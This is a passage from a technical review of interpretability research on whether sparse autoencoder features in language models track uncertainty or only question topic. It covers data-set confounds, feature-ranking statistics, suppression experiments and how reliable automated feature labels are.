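In the other experiment, he tested whether rivalry predicts correct answers. Correlations across questions cannot be computed for a single question, so for each question he took the 50 most active features and measured how far their decoder directions pointed away from one another. This rivalry score had an AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.808 for the probability of the model's top token. The rivalry score depends only on which features are active, so it may partly reflect the kind of question. Comparing it with a topic-only baseline,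 which predicts correctness from the kind of question alone, would show how much of the 0.689 comes from that.

### Does the PopQA split hold the domain constant?

Harshavardhan describes his split as "holding domain, question format, and answer type constant", but PopQA's design makes this doubtful. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built the data set from 16 types of relation, such as occupation, capital, author and colour. Each type has its own question template, and the answers include people, cities and colours. The split could hold all this constant only if each relation type made up about the same share of both groups, and Harshavardhan gives no counts by relation type.

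His description of the questions suggests that the shares differ. His low-entropy examples are capitals of major countries and authors of canonical works, while his high-entropy examples are directors of rare films and composers of little-known works. Mallen and colleagues also found that accuracy depends on the relation type. Models did relatively well on countries and sports, often by guessing from surface clues, and worse on occupations, authors and directors.

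The entropy measure itself probably separates relation types. Eight different first words can give a score of at most ln 8 / ln 20 ≈ 0.69, so a question needs at least nine to count as ambiguous. If a model answers red, blue, green and white equally often, the score is only ln 4 / ln 20 ≈ 0.46, and the question counts as unambiguous. Guesses at a film director, however, can start with any of hundreds of first names. The score also depends on phrasing. If every answer begins "The director of", the score is zero even when the names all differ.

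A different mix of relation types could produce rivalry without any competition between concepts. Suppose each relation type has a feature that is active only on questions of that type. Two such features are never active together, so they are negatively correlated. The correlation is −0.33 in a group with four equally common relation types and −0.11 in a group with ten. A group dominated by a few relation types would therefore show stronger rivalry between these features than a more varied group, regardless of how sure the model is of its answers.

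*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes the same risk for classifiers trained to predict whether a model knows an answer. If a model usually fails on questions about people's fields of work, the classifier can learn to predict failure for all such questions, including one about Abraham Lincoln that the model can answer.

This would be easy to fix, because PopQA gives the relation type of every question. Drawing 12 ambiguous and 12 unambiguous questions from each of the 16 types would give two groups of 192, almost as many as Harshavardhan used. Colour questions might need a lower threshold, and some types might need a pool larger than 2,000 questions.

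Even then, the groups would differ in how well known their subjects are. Mallen and colleagues measured popularity by Wikipedia page views and found that models were more accurate on popular subjects for almost all relation types. The correlation was roughly 0.4 for the strongest GPT-3 model they tested. Obscurity is probably a cause of the model's uncertainty, so balancing the groups by popularity as well could remove part of what the researcher wants to study. It is safer to record page views and check afterwards whether a feature correlates with them.

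### What "layer 0" means

In Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues use layer 0 for the first transformer block after the embedding, which is the vector a token has before the first layer. Their layer-0 residual-stream SAEs read the output of that block. The model card for Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* puts SAEs for token embeddings in a separate folder, and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, also lists the layer-0 SAE's input as the residual stream after the first block. Harshavardhan interprets the layer-0 result as a sign that the embedding already encodes uncertainty, which does not match this numbering.

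A token's embedding depends only on the token itself, so if every prompt ended with the same question mark, the features at that embedding would be identical for every question and there would be no correlations to compare. By the end of the first block, attention may have copied words such as "director" or "capital" to the last token, but the model has done little computation for retrieving who directed a film. A difference at layer 0 is therefore more likely to reflect the question's wording than uncertainty about the answer. Repeating the comparison within a single relation type, where only the name changes, would test this.

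Layer numbers are easy to get wrong because software often returns a list of activations that begins with the embedding. The list for a model with *L* blocks then has *L* + 1 entries, as in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, and the output of Gemma Scope's layer 0 is entry 1. Matching each SAE to the entry with the same number would give the layer-0 SAE the embedding, which it was never trained on, and every other SAE the output of the layer before its own.

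The activation function in *Feature Rivalry* also differs from Gemma Scope's. Harshavardhan writes the features as a plain ReLU, whereas Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which also sets small positive values to zero. For example, if three features, each with a threshold of 2, have values of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 before activation, JumpReLU returns 0, 0 and 3, while ReLU keeps all three values. If the code follows the formula, the correlations include many weak activations that the SAE would have set to zero, and the 50 most active features may include some that should be inactive. If the code calls the SAE library's own encoder, the formula may only be shorthand. Neuronpedia lists the layer-0 SAE's architecture as "jumprelu" but its activation function as "relu", which makes the two easy to confuse.

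Harshavardhan also used SAEs trained on the base model with the instruction-tuned one, which is a smaller mismatch. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B worked almost as well on the instruction-tuned version, judged by their effect on the model's predictions.

### What to record for each question

A researcher can check for most of these problems later if they record more than the feature activations for each question. Keeping all the sampled answers lets them compare entropy by first word, by wording and by meaning without running the model again. The record should also include the rule for marking answers. Mallen and colleagues count an answer as correct if it contains an accepted answer anywhere, so a reply that lists several candidates may pass. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for PopQA* shows that each question comes with its relation type, correct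 answer and page views. The table gives a possible record for the invented Frankenstein example.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Literature | Balancing the groups and comparing within a subject |
| Relation type | Author | Separating differences in template and answer type from uncertainty |
| Length | 6 words | Finding features that follow the length of the prompt |
| Answer | All 20 samples; most common: "Mary Shelley" | Recomputing entropy and identifying abstentions |
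| Entropy | 0.33 by meaning, 0.80 by first word | Checking whether a result depends on the measure |
| Correctness | Correct, with the marking rule | Separating uncertainty from error |

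## Ranking features by confidence and by correctness

Researchers commonly rank features by one of four kinds of score. The scores favour different features, but none takes the question's topic into account, so a topic feature can rank high on all four.

### What each score favours

The simplest score is the difference between a feature's average activations in the two groups, which favours features with large activations. Cohen's *d* removes this dependence on scale by dividing the difference by the pooled standard deviation, which combines the spread within each group:

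$$d = \frac{\bar f_1 - \bar f_2}{s_p}$$

The Mann-Whitney test uses only the order of the activations. Its statistic, *U*, is the AUROC multiplied by the number of pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The p-value depends on both the size of the difference and the number of questions, so with enough questions even an AUROC of 0.51 is significant.

Mutual information measures how much a feature's activation reduces uncertainty about the label *y*:

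$$I(f; y) = H(y) - H(y \mid f)$$

*H*(*y*) is the entropy of the label, and *H*(*y* | *f*) is the average entropy that remains once the activation is known. Mutual information can detect a feature that is moderately active on wrong answers and either inactive or very active on right ones. Researchers often estimate it by sorting activations into bins, which inflates the estimate when there are many bins and few questions. With 50 bins and 1,000 questions, a feature unrelated to the label would score about 0.035 bits on average.

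Sparse logistic regression scores all the features together. It predicts the log-odds of a wrong answer from a weighted sum of activations, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. It favours features that add information the others lack, and tends to keep only one of several near-duplicates, so it can miss most of a signal that many features share. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that classifiers using small sets of neurons were poor at detecting false statements, and that accuracy kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons.

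*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) finds that sparse logistic regression and a ranking by AUROC select largely different neurons. For four of the text generators, the regression kept 58 to 74 neurons, while the AUROC ranking kept 238 to 784. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tests selection methods on concepts that tend to occur together. Regression chose better neurons when the number of neurons was limited to fewer than about five, and the difference in means generally overtook it when the limit was between five and ten.

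The table shows the scores for the two features from the earlier geography and statistics example. One is active on every statistics question, and the other is active more often on wrong answers in both subjects. Both have an activation of 1 when active.

| Score | Statistics feature | Uncertainty feature |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Cohen's *d* | 1.06 | 0.93 |
| AUROC, from the Mann-Whitney test | 0.738 | 0.700 |
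| Mutual information, in bits | 0.147 | 0.108 |
| Weight in a logistic regression on both features, without a penalty | 2.20 | 1.79 |

Every score ranks the statistics feature first. Fitting the two features together does not fix this, because the subject of a question adds information about whether the answer is wrong. A simple remedy in logistic regression is to add an unpenalized indicator for each subject. The statistics feature then adds no further information, so its weight falls to zero.

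The other remedy is to choose different questions. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for a neuron that responds to politicians. If the comparison group has no political content, a neuron for politics in general will do equally well, and if the group consists of random words, a neuron for people will too.

### Mutual information in RAGLens

*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) uses mutual information to detect answers that contradict or go beyond the documents a model was given. Its detector, RAGLens, takes each feature's maximum activation over the tokens of the answer, sorts the values into 50 bins with roughly equal numbers of answers, and keeps the 1,000 features with the highest mutual information. A final model learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up their contributions. With Llama2-7B,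 RAGLens reached an AUROC of 0.841 on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that people checked against their sources.

Xiong and colleagues also derive that, for a rarely active feature, the mutual information grows in proportion to the length of the answer and to the square of the difference between the feature's activation rates in faithful and unfaithful answers. The formula does not account for the reason for this difference, so a feature for opening hours would rank highly if the model often invented opening hours, even if the feature were just as active on correct opening hours. The derivation also assumes that both kinds of answer have the same length. If unfaithful answers are longer, a feature is more likely to be active somewhere in them, even at the same rate per token.

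RAGLens found a feature in Llama2-13B that is active on invented opening hours and ratings. When Xiong and colleagues altered the source documents, the activations of selected features changed, which tracking the answer's subject alone would not explain. But performance varied between tasks. A Llama2-7B detector trained on descriptions written from structured data had an AUROC of 0.845 on that task and 0.539 on summaries. A detector trained on summaries scored 0.819 on summaries and 0.825 on question answering, but only 0.644 on the descriptions. The selected features seem to include both general signs of unfaithfulness and signs specific to one kind of text.

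### Correcting for thousands of tests

Testing many features produces false positives by chance. If a researcher tests 10,000 features that have no relation to the label, about 500 will have a p-value below 0.05. Two corrections are common. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which limits the probability of even one false positive. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the features selected. It sorts the *m* p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest *k* for which:

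$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,\alpha}{m}$$

Benjamini-Hochberg then keeps the first *k* features. Suppose five features have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.3, and α is 0.05. Without correction, four are significant. Bonferroni keeps only the first, which is below 0.01. Benjamini-Hochberg compares the values with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 and keeps three. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) recommends Benjamini-Hochberg for exploratory work because it is much less strict than Bonferroni. The basic procedure assumes independent tests, as *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) notes, but SAE features often occur together.

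Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses a method that allows for such correlations. He took the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia-70M, a small open model, and film reviews labelled positive or negative. For each feature he generated a "knockoff", an artificial variable with the same correlations to the other features but no information of its own about the label. He then fitted a sparse logistic regression to the features and their knockoffs. A feature passed if its weight exceeded its knockoff's by a threshold chosen to keep the expected share of false positives below 10%. Of the 512 features, 129 passed.

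The method tests only whether a feature is associated with the label given the other features, though Enkhbayar describes the selected features as genuine and the rest as noise or spurious correlations. A topic feature can be selected because its association with error is real. The statistics feature's correlation with error is almost 14 standard errors from zero, well above the roughly 5.5 required by a Bonferroni correction for a million tests.

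### Dividing questions by confidence and correctness

Patel and colleagues go beyond a single ranking and try to separate features for uncertainty from features for error. They split the 14,042 questions in MMLU's test set into halves of about 7,021, using one to find features and the other to check the results. They studied Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Scope and Gemma-2-9B with Gemma Scope, using one SAE per layer.

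Questions with an entropy below the 25th percentile counted as confident and those above the 75th as uncertain. Patel and colleagues left out the middle half and divided the rest by whether the model's answer was correct. They then made two comparisons with the Mann-Whitney test:

| Comparison | Held constant | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain and correct with confident and correct | Correctness | Confidence |
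| Confident and incorrect with confident and correct | Confidence | Correctness |

A feature passed the confidence comparison if it was more active on uncertain answers, and the correctness comparison if it was more active on incorrect answers, with a p-value below 0.05 in each case. Patel and colleagues call features that passed only the confidence comparison "pure uncertainty" features, those that passed only the correctness comparison "pure incorrectness" features, and those that passed both "confounded" features.

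| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Pure uncertainty | 700 | 7,766 |
| Pure incorrectness | 255 | 3,778 |
| Confounded | 102 | 934 |

A feature is called "pure" when the other comparison shows no significant difference, which may only mean that there were too few questions. A model is seldom wrong when its entropy is low, so the confident and incorrect group is probably small. When Patel and colleagues divided the questions at the median entropy instead, the number of confounded features in Llama grew 4.6 times. Only 38.7% of the pure uncertainty features and 7.5% of the pure incorrectness features stayed in their categories, compared with 90.2% of the confounded ones. Larger groups make small differences easier to detect. The wider confident group also allows more variation in entropy, so its wrong answers may be less confident than its right ones.

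### Suppressing the features

Patel and colleagues tested what the features do by setting them to zero at the final token. To do this, they subtracted each feature's direction, multiplied by its activation, from the original residual-stream vector. This kept the information that the SAE fails to capture.

They first took the features with the largest *d*, up to five per layer and category, and suppressed them one at a time. They kept a feature if suppressing it lowered the average entropy without lowering accuracy. In Llama, 55 of the 102 confounded features passed this screening. They then suppressed all the selected features together on the other half of the questions, and the table shows the effect. The random control used the same number of active features per layer and the same screening.

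| | Accuracy | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, unchanged | 61.91% | 0.824 |
| Llama, random features suppressed | 61.96% | 0.818 |
| Llama, 55 confounded features suppressed | 63.01% | 0.205 |
| Gemma, unchanged | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| Gemma, random features suppressed | 67.63% | 0.528 |
| Gemma, 39 confounded features suppressed | 67.85% | 0.278 |

The fall in entropy is large and specific to the chosen features. The gain in accuracy is much smaller, about 77 more correct answers for Llama and 14 for Gemma, and the Gemma gain could be due to chance. The intervention mostly made Llama overconfident, because a mean entropy of 0.205 is far more certainty than an accuracy of 63% justifies. Patel and colleagues conclude instead that confounded features harm the quality of the output.

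The result also depended on how the features were screened. Selecting confounded features only for lower entropy produced 86 features, and suppressing them reduced Llama's accuracy by 10.78 percentage points. Selecting only for accuracy gave almost the same result as using both criteria.

Suppressing a single pure uncertainty feature sometimes lowered accuracy sharply, by 10.21 points in the worst case, at Llama's last layer. Patel and colleagues therefore call these features essential, but 63 of the 160 they tested passed the screening, and suppressing those 63 together lowered entropy by 0.38 with little change in accuracy. Of the 137 pure incorrectness features they tested, 68% had almost no effect on accuracy. These could be false positives, or topic features that the model no longer uses at the final token, but a feature can also have little effect because others carry the same information.

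Patel and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict correctness from each layer's features. Three confounded features at layer 18 had an AUROC of 0.787, close to the 0.805 for output entropy. The model could raise its accuracy to 81.29% by answering only the 52.8% of questions with a predicted probability of correctness of at least 0.6. They compared the classifier with entropy but not with a topic-only baseline. Some of the gain may come from skipping questions in hard subjects, which the model could also do using a table of accuracy by subject.

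### What the comparisons leave uncontrolled

Comparing uncertain correct answers with confident correct ones holds correctness constant but not the subject. Suppose there are 1,600 confident correct answers, 10% of them about professional law, and 700 uncertain correct answers, 40% of them about law. A feature that is active only on law questions has a *d* of 0.81 and differs between the groups by almost 17 standard errors. Suppose there are also 150 confident incorrect answers, 12% of them about law. In the correctness comparison, between these and the confident correct answers, the feature differs by less than one standard error. The law feature therefore counts as a pure uncertainty feature, although it carries no information about which law questions the model is unsure of.

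If law made up 30% of the confident and incorrect answers instead, the feature would pass both comparisons and count as confounded. A topic feature's category therefore depends on which topics the model gets confidently wrong. Patel and colleagues' caveat about domain covers this case.

Prompts can differ in more than subject. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. When they pooled the groups instead, differences between groups typically accounted for most of the weight a linear probe gave a feature. In MMLU, a feature for the letter "A" could look like an uncertainty feature if the model tended to choose A when unsure.

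Some features may also have passed by chance, because Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features without correcting for multiple comparisons. With 5,000 tests and no real differences, about 125 features would pass a two-sided test in the required direction. In Llama, 802 features passed the confidence comparison and 357 passed the correctness comparison, so false positives could be a large share of the incorrectness features. A correction would remove many of the incorrectness features but keep the law feature.

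Some effects are large enough to count against a topic explanation. The strongest pure uncertainty features, in the last layers, have a *d* above 6, so their values on confident and uncertain questions barely overlap. A topic feature could reach this only if the two groups of questions came from almost entirely different subjects. These features more likely track the answer probabilities, which the model has nearly finished computing by those layers. The concern that a feature tracks topic applies mainly to features with a *d* of around 1 or less.

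### Transfer to ARC-Challenge and RACE

The best evidence that the features are not specific to MMLU's subjects comes from two other multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and RACE (reading comprehension questions about long passages). Patel and colleagues suppressed the features they had selected on one benchmark and measured the effect on another.

| Selected on | Tested on | Llama: accuracy (points) | Llama: entropy | Gemma: accuracy (points) | Gemma: entropy |
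|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | ARC-Challenge | +0.81 | −0.495 | +0.23 | −0.102 |
| MMLU | RACE | +0.70 | −0.455 | +0.63 | −0.291 |
| RACE | MMLU | +0.75 | −0.245 | +0.16 | −0.040 |

A feature for professional law should be inactive on most RACE passages, and suppressing an inactive feature changes nothing. The 0.455 drop in Llama's entropy on RACE must therefore come from features that are active across very different texts. ARC-Challenge is a weaker test because MMLU also includes school science.

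However, the test covers the 55 features as a group, so a few general features could produce the whole effect while topic features contribute nothing. All three benchmarks also ask for a letter, so the general features could be involved in choosing between letters without tracking how unsure the model is. Guo and colleagues show that a feature's correlation with an outcome does not generally determine the effect of changing that feature, so an effect on entropy is only indirect evidence of what a feature's activation tracks. Most importantly, Patel and colleagues transferred only confounded features, so there is no such evidence for the 700 pure uncertainty features, to which the doubt about topic applies most directly.

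Repeating the search with the same mix of subjects in every group would test whether topic explains the features. The correctness comparison would lose much of its power, because each half of MMLU has about 123 questions per subject on average, and the confident and incorrect group may include only a few from each subject. The confidence comparison needs only correct answers, so it should be feasible in most subjects. Shuffling the confidence labels within each subject would show how many features pass by chance. If most of the 700 features still passed the balanced search, topic could not explain them. If most dropped out, but a search using equally small, unbalanced groups still found them, the original list would consist largely of topic features.

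Neither comparison uses the answers that are both uncertain and incorrect, so these can serve as another check. A feature that tracks uncertainty should also be more active on them than on confident, incorrect answers on the same subjects.

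## What automated labels say about a feature

A search like Patel and colleagues' can return hundreds of candidate features, too many for a researcher to interpret by hand. Researchers usually rely instead on automated labels, which are short descriptions that a language model generates from text on which a feature is active. That text usually differs from the questions under study, so a label such as "statistical terms" or "expressions of uncertainty" can mislead researchers about whether the feature tracks topic or uncertainty in those questions.

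### From activating text to a label

A researcher runs a large collection of text, often from the web, through the language model and the SAE and records where the feature is active. A second language model, the labeller, then receives some of these passages with the active tokens marked and describes what they have in common. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published an open-source version of this pipeline in 2024. It gives the example of a feature that is active on "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", which a labeller should recognise as idioms.

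EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. More capable language models wrote better labels. Giving the labeller more information, such as the tokens a feature makes more likely, did not improve scores significantly, and prompting it to reason step by step often made its labels vaguer.

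### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Researchers score a label by how well another language model, the scorer, can use it to predict the feature's activations on new text.

In simulation, the scorer predicts an activation for every token. The score is the correlation between the predictions *â* and the true activations *a* over all tokens *t* in the test passages:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

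In detection, the scorer only decides whether a whole passage activates the feature. EleutherAI used 50 activating passages per feature, five from each tenth of the range of activations, and 20 random passages that did not activate it. In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature. EleutherAI used 70 activating passages, 50 with activating tokens marked and 20 with randomly chosen inactive tokens marked. EleutherAI estimated that scoring a million features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost $2,540 for either method, compared with $96,000 for simulation.

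The usual score for detection and fuzzing is balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the positive and negative cases:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{(\text{share of positives accepted}) + (\text{share of negatives rejected})}{2}$$

Suppose a feature is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", an example that EleutherAI uses. In a detection test, 30 of the 50 activating passages contain "don't stop", the other 20 contain "won't stop", and none of the 20 inactive passages contains "stop". The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow and scores (0.6 + 1) / 2 = 0.8. The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad but scores a perfect 1. If all the inactive passages had contained phrases such as "bus stop", the broad label would have scored only 0.5.

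Random web pages are poor negative examples for testing whether a feature tracks topic or uncertainty. If a feature is active only on statistics questions that the model is unsure of, the labels "statistics questions" and "difficult exam questions" could both score close to 1, because a random web page is neither. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) address this by searching for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. They argue that automated labels tend to be too broad and to miss when a feature responds to several unrelated things. They also divide each label into components and refine it repeatedly through a branching search, and both changes improved the labels.

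### How much a high score shows

The three scores only partly agree. The average of the detection and fuzzing scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score in EleutherAI's tests, and the fuzzing scorer missed almost all wrongly marked passages.

A scorer may also get a good score without using the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random GPT-2 features. In 91.3% of the activating passages, the strongest activation was on the middle token, because the pipeline had cropped the text around it. A rule that accepts a passage whenever its middle token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code. When Chen used random marks in the inactive passages instead, the rule scored 0.880 and was no longer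 significantly better than the language models.

The language models rarely followed this cue in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer, so they may not have relied on it. Chen recommends comparing each score with the score of the best rule that ignores the label, and with the score of a label from another feature. On passages cut at random positions, one scorer's simulation correlation was 0.331 with the correct labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so those labels did carry information.

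Scores also vary with details of the procedure. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed the text collection, the random choice of passages, the labeller and the wording of the label. They calculated the share of variation in scores that came from stable differences between features. A share below 0.5 counts as poor. For detection, which they judge the most stable method overall, the share across text collections was 0.15 for features of Pythia-160M and 0.41 for features of Apertus-8B. Across random choices of passages, it was 0.18 and 0.07 respectively. Some differences between collections may be real, since a feature for one subject might be easy to describe in encyclopedia articles and hard in computer code. But scores were also inconsistent between two collections of general web text. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording of the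 label changed.

Even a reliable score would not show that the model uses the feature's direction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose decoder directions had to stay close to random starting values. Labels for these features had a mean detection accuracy of 0.88, close to the 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. The constrained SAEs could still learn a lot, because the encoder trained freely and each decoder direction could turn by up to 37 degrees. When the researchers fixed a random encoder instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. They present their results as a criticism of the scores, not as a verdict on SAEs.

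### Weak activations on unfamiliar text

A label written from web text may not describe what a feature does at the final token of an exam question. Suppose a feature's activation reaches 40 on web passages such as "it is unclear whether", but is only between 2 and 5 at the colon that ends exam questions about hypothesis testing. A labeller given only the web passages with the highest activations will describe the feature as "expressions of doubt". None of its examples will resemble the exam questions that made the feature a candidate.

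EleutherAI found that labels based only on the examples that activated a feature most strongly were too narrow, and that drawing examples from the whole range of activations produced better labels. Weak activations were still harder to predict than strong ones.

One way to find a bad label is to write new text from it and check whether the feature activates. EleutherAI had a language model write ten examples for each of 300 labels, and for a significant fraction the feature did not respond. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions, but text written from that label did not activate it at all. Another feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

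### Inputs and effects

Labels based on activating text describe a feature's inputs and can miss its effect on the model's output. EleutherAI found a feature in the small model Pythia that was active on function words and punctuation with no apparent pattern. Its purpose was clearer from its effect on the next token, which was to make words such as "she" and "her" more likely. A similar feature could be active on the colon after "Answer" and make hedging words more likely, but a labeller would probably call it a punctuation feature.

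*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduces intervention scoring for such features. This method evaluates a description of what happens when researchers change a feature's activation. But Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same features from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and found that few had a consistent effect on the output. So a feature with a clear label can still influence the answer differently from one question to the next.

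### "Uncertainty" on Neuronpedia

Labels that mention uncertainty usually refer to words of doubt in the text. The table shows three examples from Neuronpedia. The last column lists some of the tokens whose logits the feature raises most, calculated from the feature's direction and the model's output weights without running the later layers.

| Feature | Label by GPT-4o-mini | Share of tokens on which it is active | Tokens made more likely |
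|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15, no. 559 | "sentences expressing uncertainty or lack of experience regarding a topic" | 0.190% | "haven", "personally", "knowledge", Chinese for "don't know" |
| GPT-2 small, layer 5, no. 9899 | "phrases expressing uncertainty or lack of knowledge about situations or concepts" | 0.396% | "entails", "fuss", "really", "meant" |
| GPT-2 small, layer 4, no. 363 | "expressions of uncertainty" | 0.014% | "ly", "ingly", "ially", "ively" |

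The Llama feature's entry on Neuronpedia is based on 24,576 passages from SlimPajama, a large collection of mostly web text. The tokens it lists fit sentences such as "I haven't tried it personally", in which a writer admits to lacking experience. The entries for the two GPT-2 features use OpenWebText, another web collection. The tokens listed for the layer-5 feature fit phrases such as "no idea what it entails" or "what all the fuss is about". The word endings listed for the layer-4 feature suggest that it is active partway through particular words.

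A writer's doubt and the model's uncertainty can easily differ. After "I have no idea what all the fuss is", a model can be almost certain that the next word is "about". A model might use the same feature for a writer's doubt and for its own uncertainty, but testing this requires comparing the feature's activations with the model's probabilities, which the labeller doesn't have.

### What a "statistics" label does not rule out

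A feature can track the model's uncertainty even when its label names only a subject, so it is also a mistake to dismiss a feature because of such a label. Suppose a feature has an activation of 8 on statistics questions the model is unsure of, 4 on those it is sure of, and 0 on everything else. In a detection test, the label "statistics questions" gets a perfect score of 1, because the feature is active on all statistics questions and nothing else. Yet within statistics, the activation separates uncertain from confident answers with an AUROC of 1. The statistics feature in the earlier two-subject example had the same activation on every statistics question, but no label could have established that.

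Scoring a label on activation strength would reveal the difference. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tests scoring methods on 80 synthetic features, using sets of three scenes with high, middle and zero activation. Two competing descriptions both predict that the first two scenes are active and the third is not, but they rank the two active scenes differently. A scorer that gives only yes-or-no answers cannot distinguish them.

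A feature that tracks the model's uncertainty only on statistics questions could help predict which statistics answers are wrong, though it is neither a topic feature nor an uncertainty feature as defined here.

### Trying to prove a label wrong

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested supposed "reasoning features" by looking for counterexamples. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, they selected the 100 features with the largest Cohen's *d* between step-by-step reasoning and general web text. They then took the tokens or short phrases that activated each feature most and inserted a few into ordinary text.

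Between 45% and 90% of the features in each combination became more active, with a *d* of at least 0.2. These percentages include weak effects, and they are higher because the researchers tried several ways of inserting tokens and classified each feature by its strongest result. On mathematics problems, 63 of the 100 features at layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B had a *d* of at least 0.8 and 10 showed no clear response, but at the same layer of Gemma-3-12B, the numbers were 23 and 55.

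Ma and colleagues gave a harder test to 248 features that had not responded to inserted tokens. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what pattern activated each feature. It then wrote ordinary text that contained the pattern, and it reworded passages of reasoning to avoid the pattern. Ordinary text counted as a counterexample if it produced more than half of the feature's maximum activation on reasoning. A reworded passage counted if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. After up to ten rounds, Gemini classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning features. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

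This is a strict standard, since a feature can track reasoning on most text and still get a few examples wrong when they are written to make it fail. Ma and colleagues also note that information about reasoning could be spread over many features. Their result still shows that a large difference between two kinds of text is weak evidence for a label as broad as "reasoning".

They offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might favour simple cues. In their model, each reasoning passage adds a cue of fixed size *a* in one direction and a varying part of typical size *b* across *n* other directions. The sparsity penalty λ reduces each component by λ/2 and removes any that are smaller. The expected squared size of what remains of the varying part is at most:

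$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

Suppose *a*, *b* and λ are all 1. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.5, so it keeps a quarter of its squared size. The varying part keeps at most about 5% if *n* is 16, and less than a millionth if *n* is 100. A topic could be such a cue if the model's uncertainty took a different form on every question. But if the model represented uncertainty along one consistent direction, uncertainty would be the kind of signal that survives.

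To adapt the insertion test to uncertainty features, a researcher could add a sentence about p-values to the question about Australia's capital and see whether the feature activates. The added sentence may also make the model less sure of the answer, so the researcher has to measure entropy again and use only cases where it barely changes.

### Relabelling a feature on the question set

New labels for the few features that matter to a result cost little. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe labels written from 10 activating and 10 inactive phrases. When they compared the outputs of different models, they relabelled the 200 features with the largest differences, because some existing labels were poor. A similar procedure can test whether a candidate feature follows topic or uncertainty:

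1. Divide the questions in each subject into a labelling half and a held-out half. Record each question's answer entropy and the feature's activation at the final prompt token.
2. From the labelling half, choose questions with strong, weak and zero activations, with examples of each from the same subjects wherever possible.
3. Show the labeller the text, activation and entropy of each question. Ask it for the most specific topic description that fits and for an uncertainty description, and make it choose between them.
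4. In the held-out half, pair each active question with each inactive question on the same subject. For both descriptions, count how often they correctly predict which question is active, with ties as half.
5. Repeat the scoring with descriptions taken from other features, and repeat the labelling with different examples.

The labeller needs the entropy because a question's wording does not show whether the model is unsure of the answer. Without it, the labeller can only estimate the model's uncertainty from how difficult the question looks, which depends partly on the topic. The scorer should use the recorded entropy for the same reason. If a feature is active on nearly every question in a subject, each pair can contain one strong and one weak activation instead.

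The description with the better held-out score should be kept, even if the labeller preferred the other one. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues take a related approach, using an AI agent that proposes several explanations of a feature and designs experiments to test them.

### A constructed case

Suppose a search for uncertainty features finds two candidates. Feature A has the public label "expressions of doubt", and feature B has the label "statistical terms". The held-out half contains 120 statistics questions, 60 of them about hypothesis testing. The model is unsure of most of the hypothesis-testing questions and sure of most of the others.

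| Statistics questions | Number | A active | B active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis testing, high entropy | 40 | 36 | 32 |
| Hypothesis testing, low entropy | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Other statistics, high entropy | 20 | 1 | 16 |
| Other statistics, low entropy | 40 | 2 | 4 |

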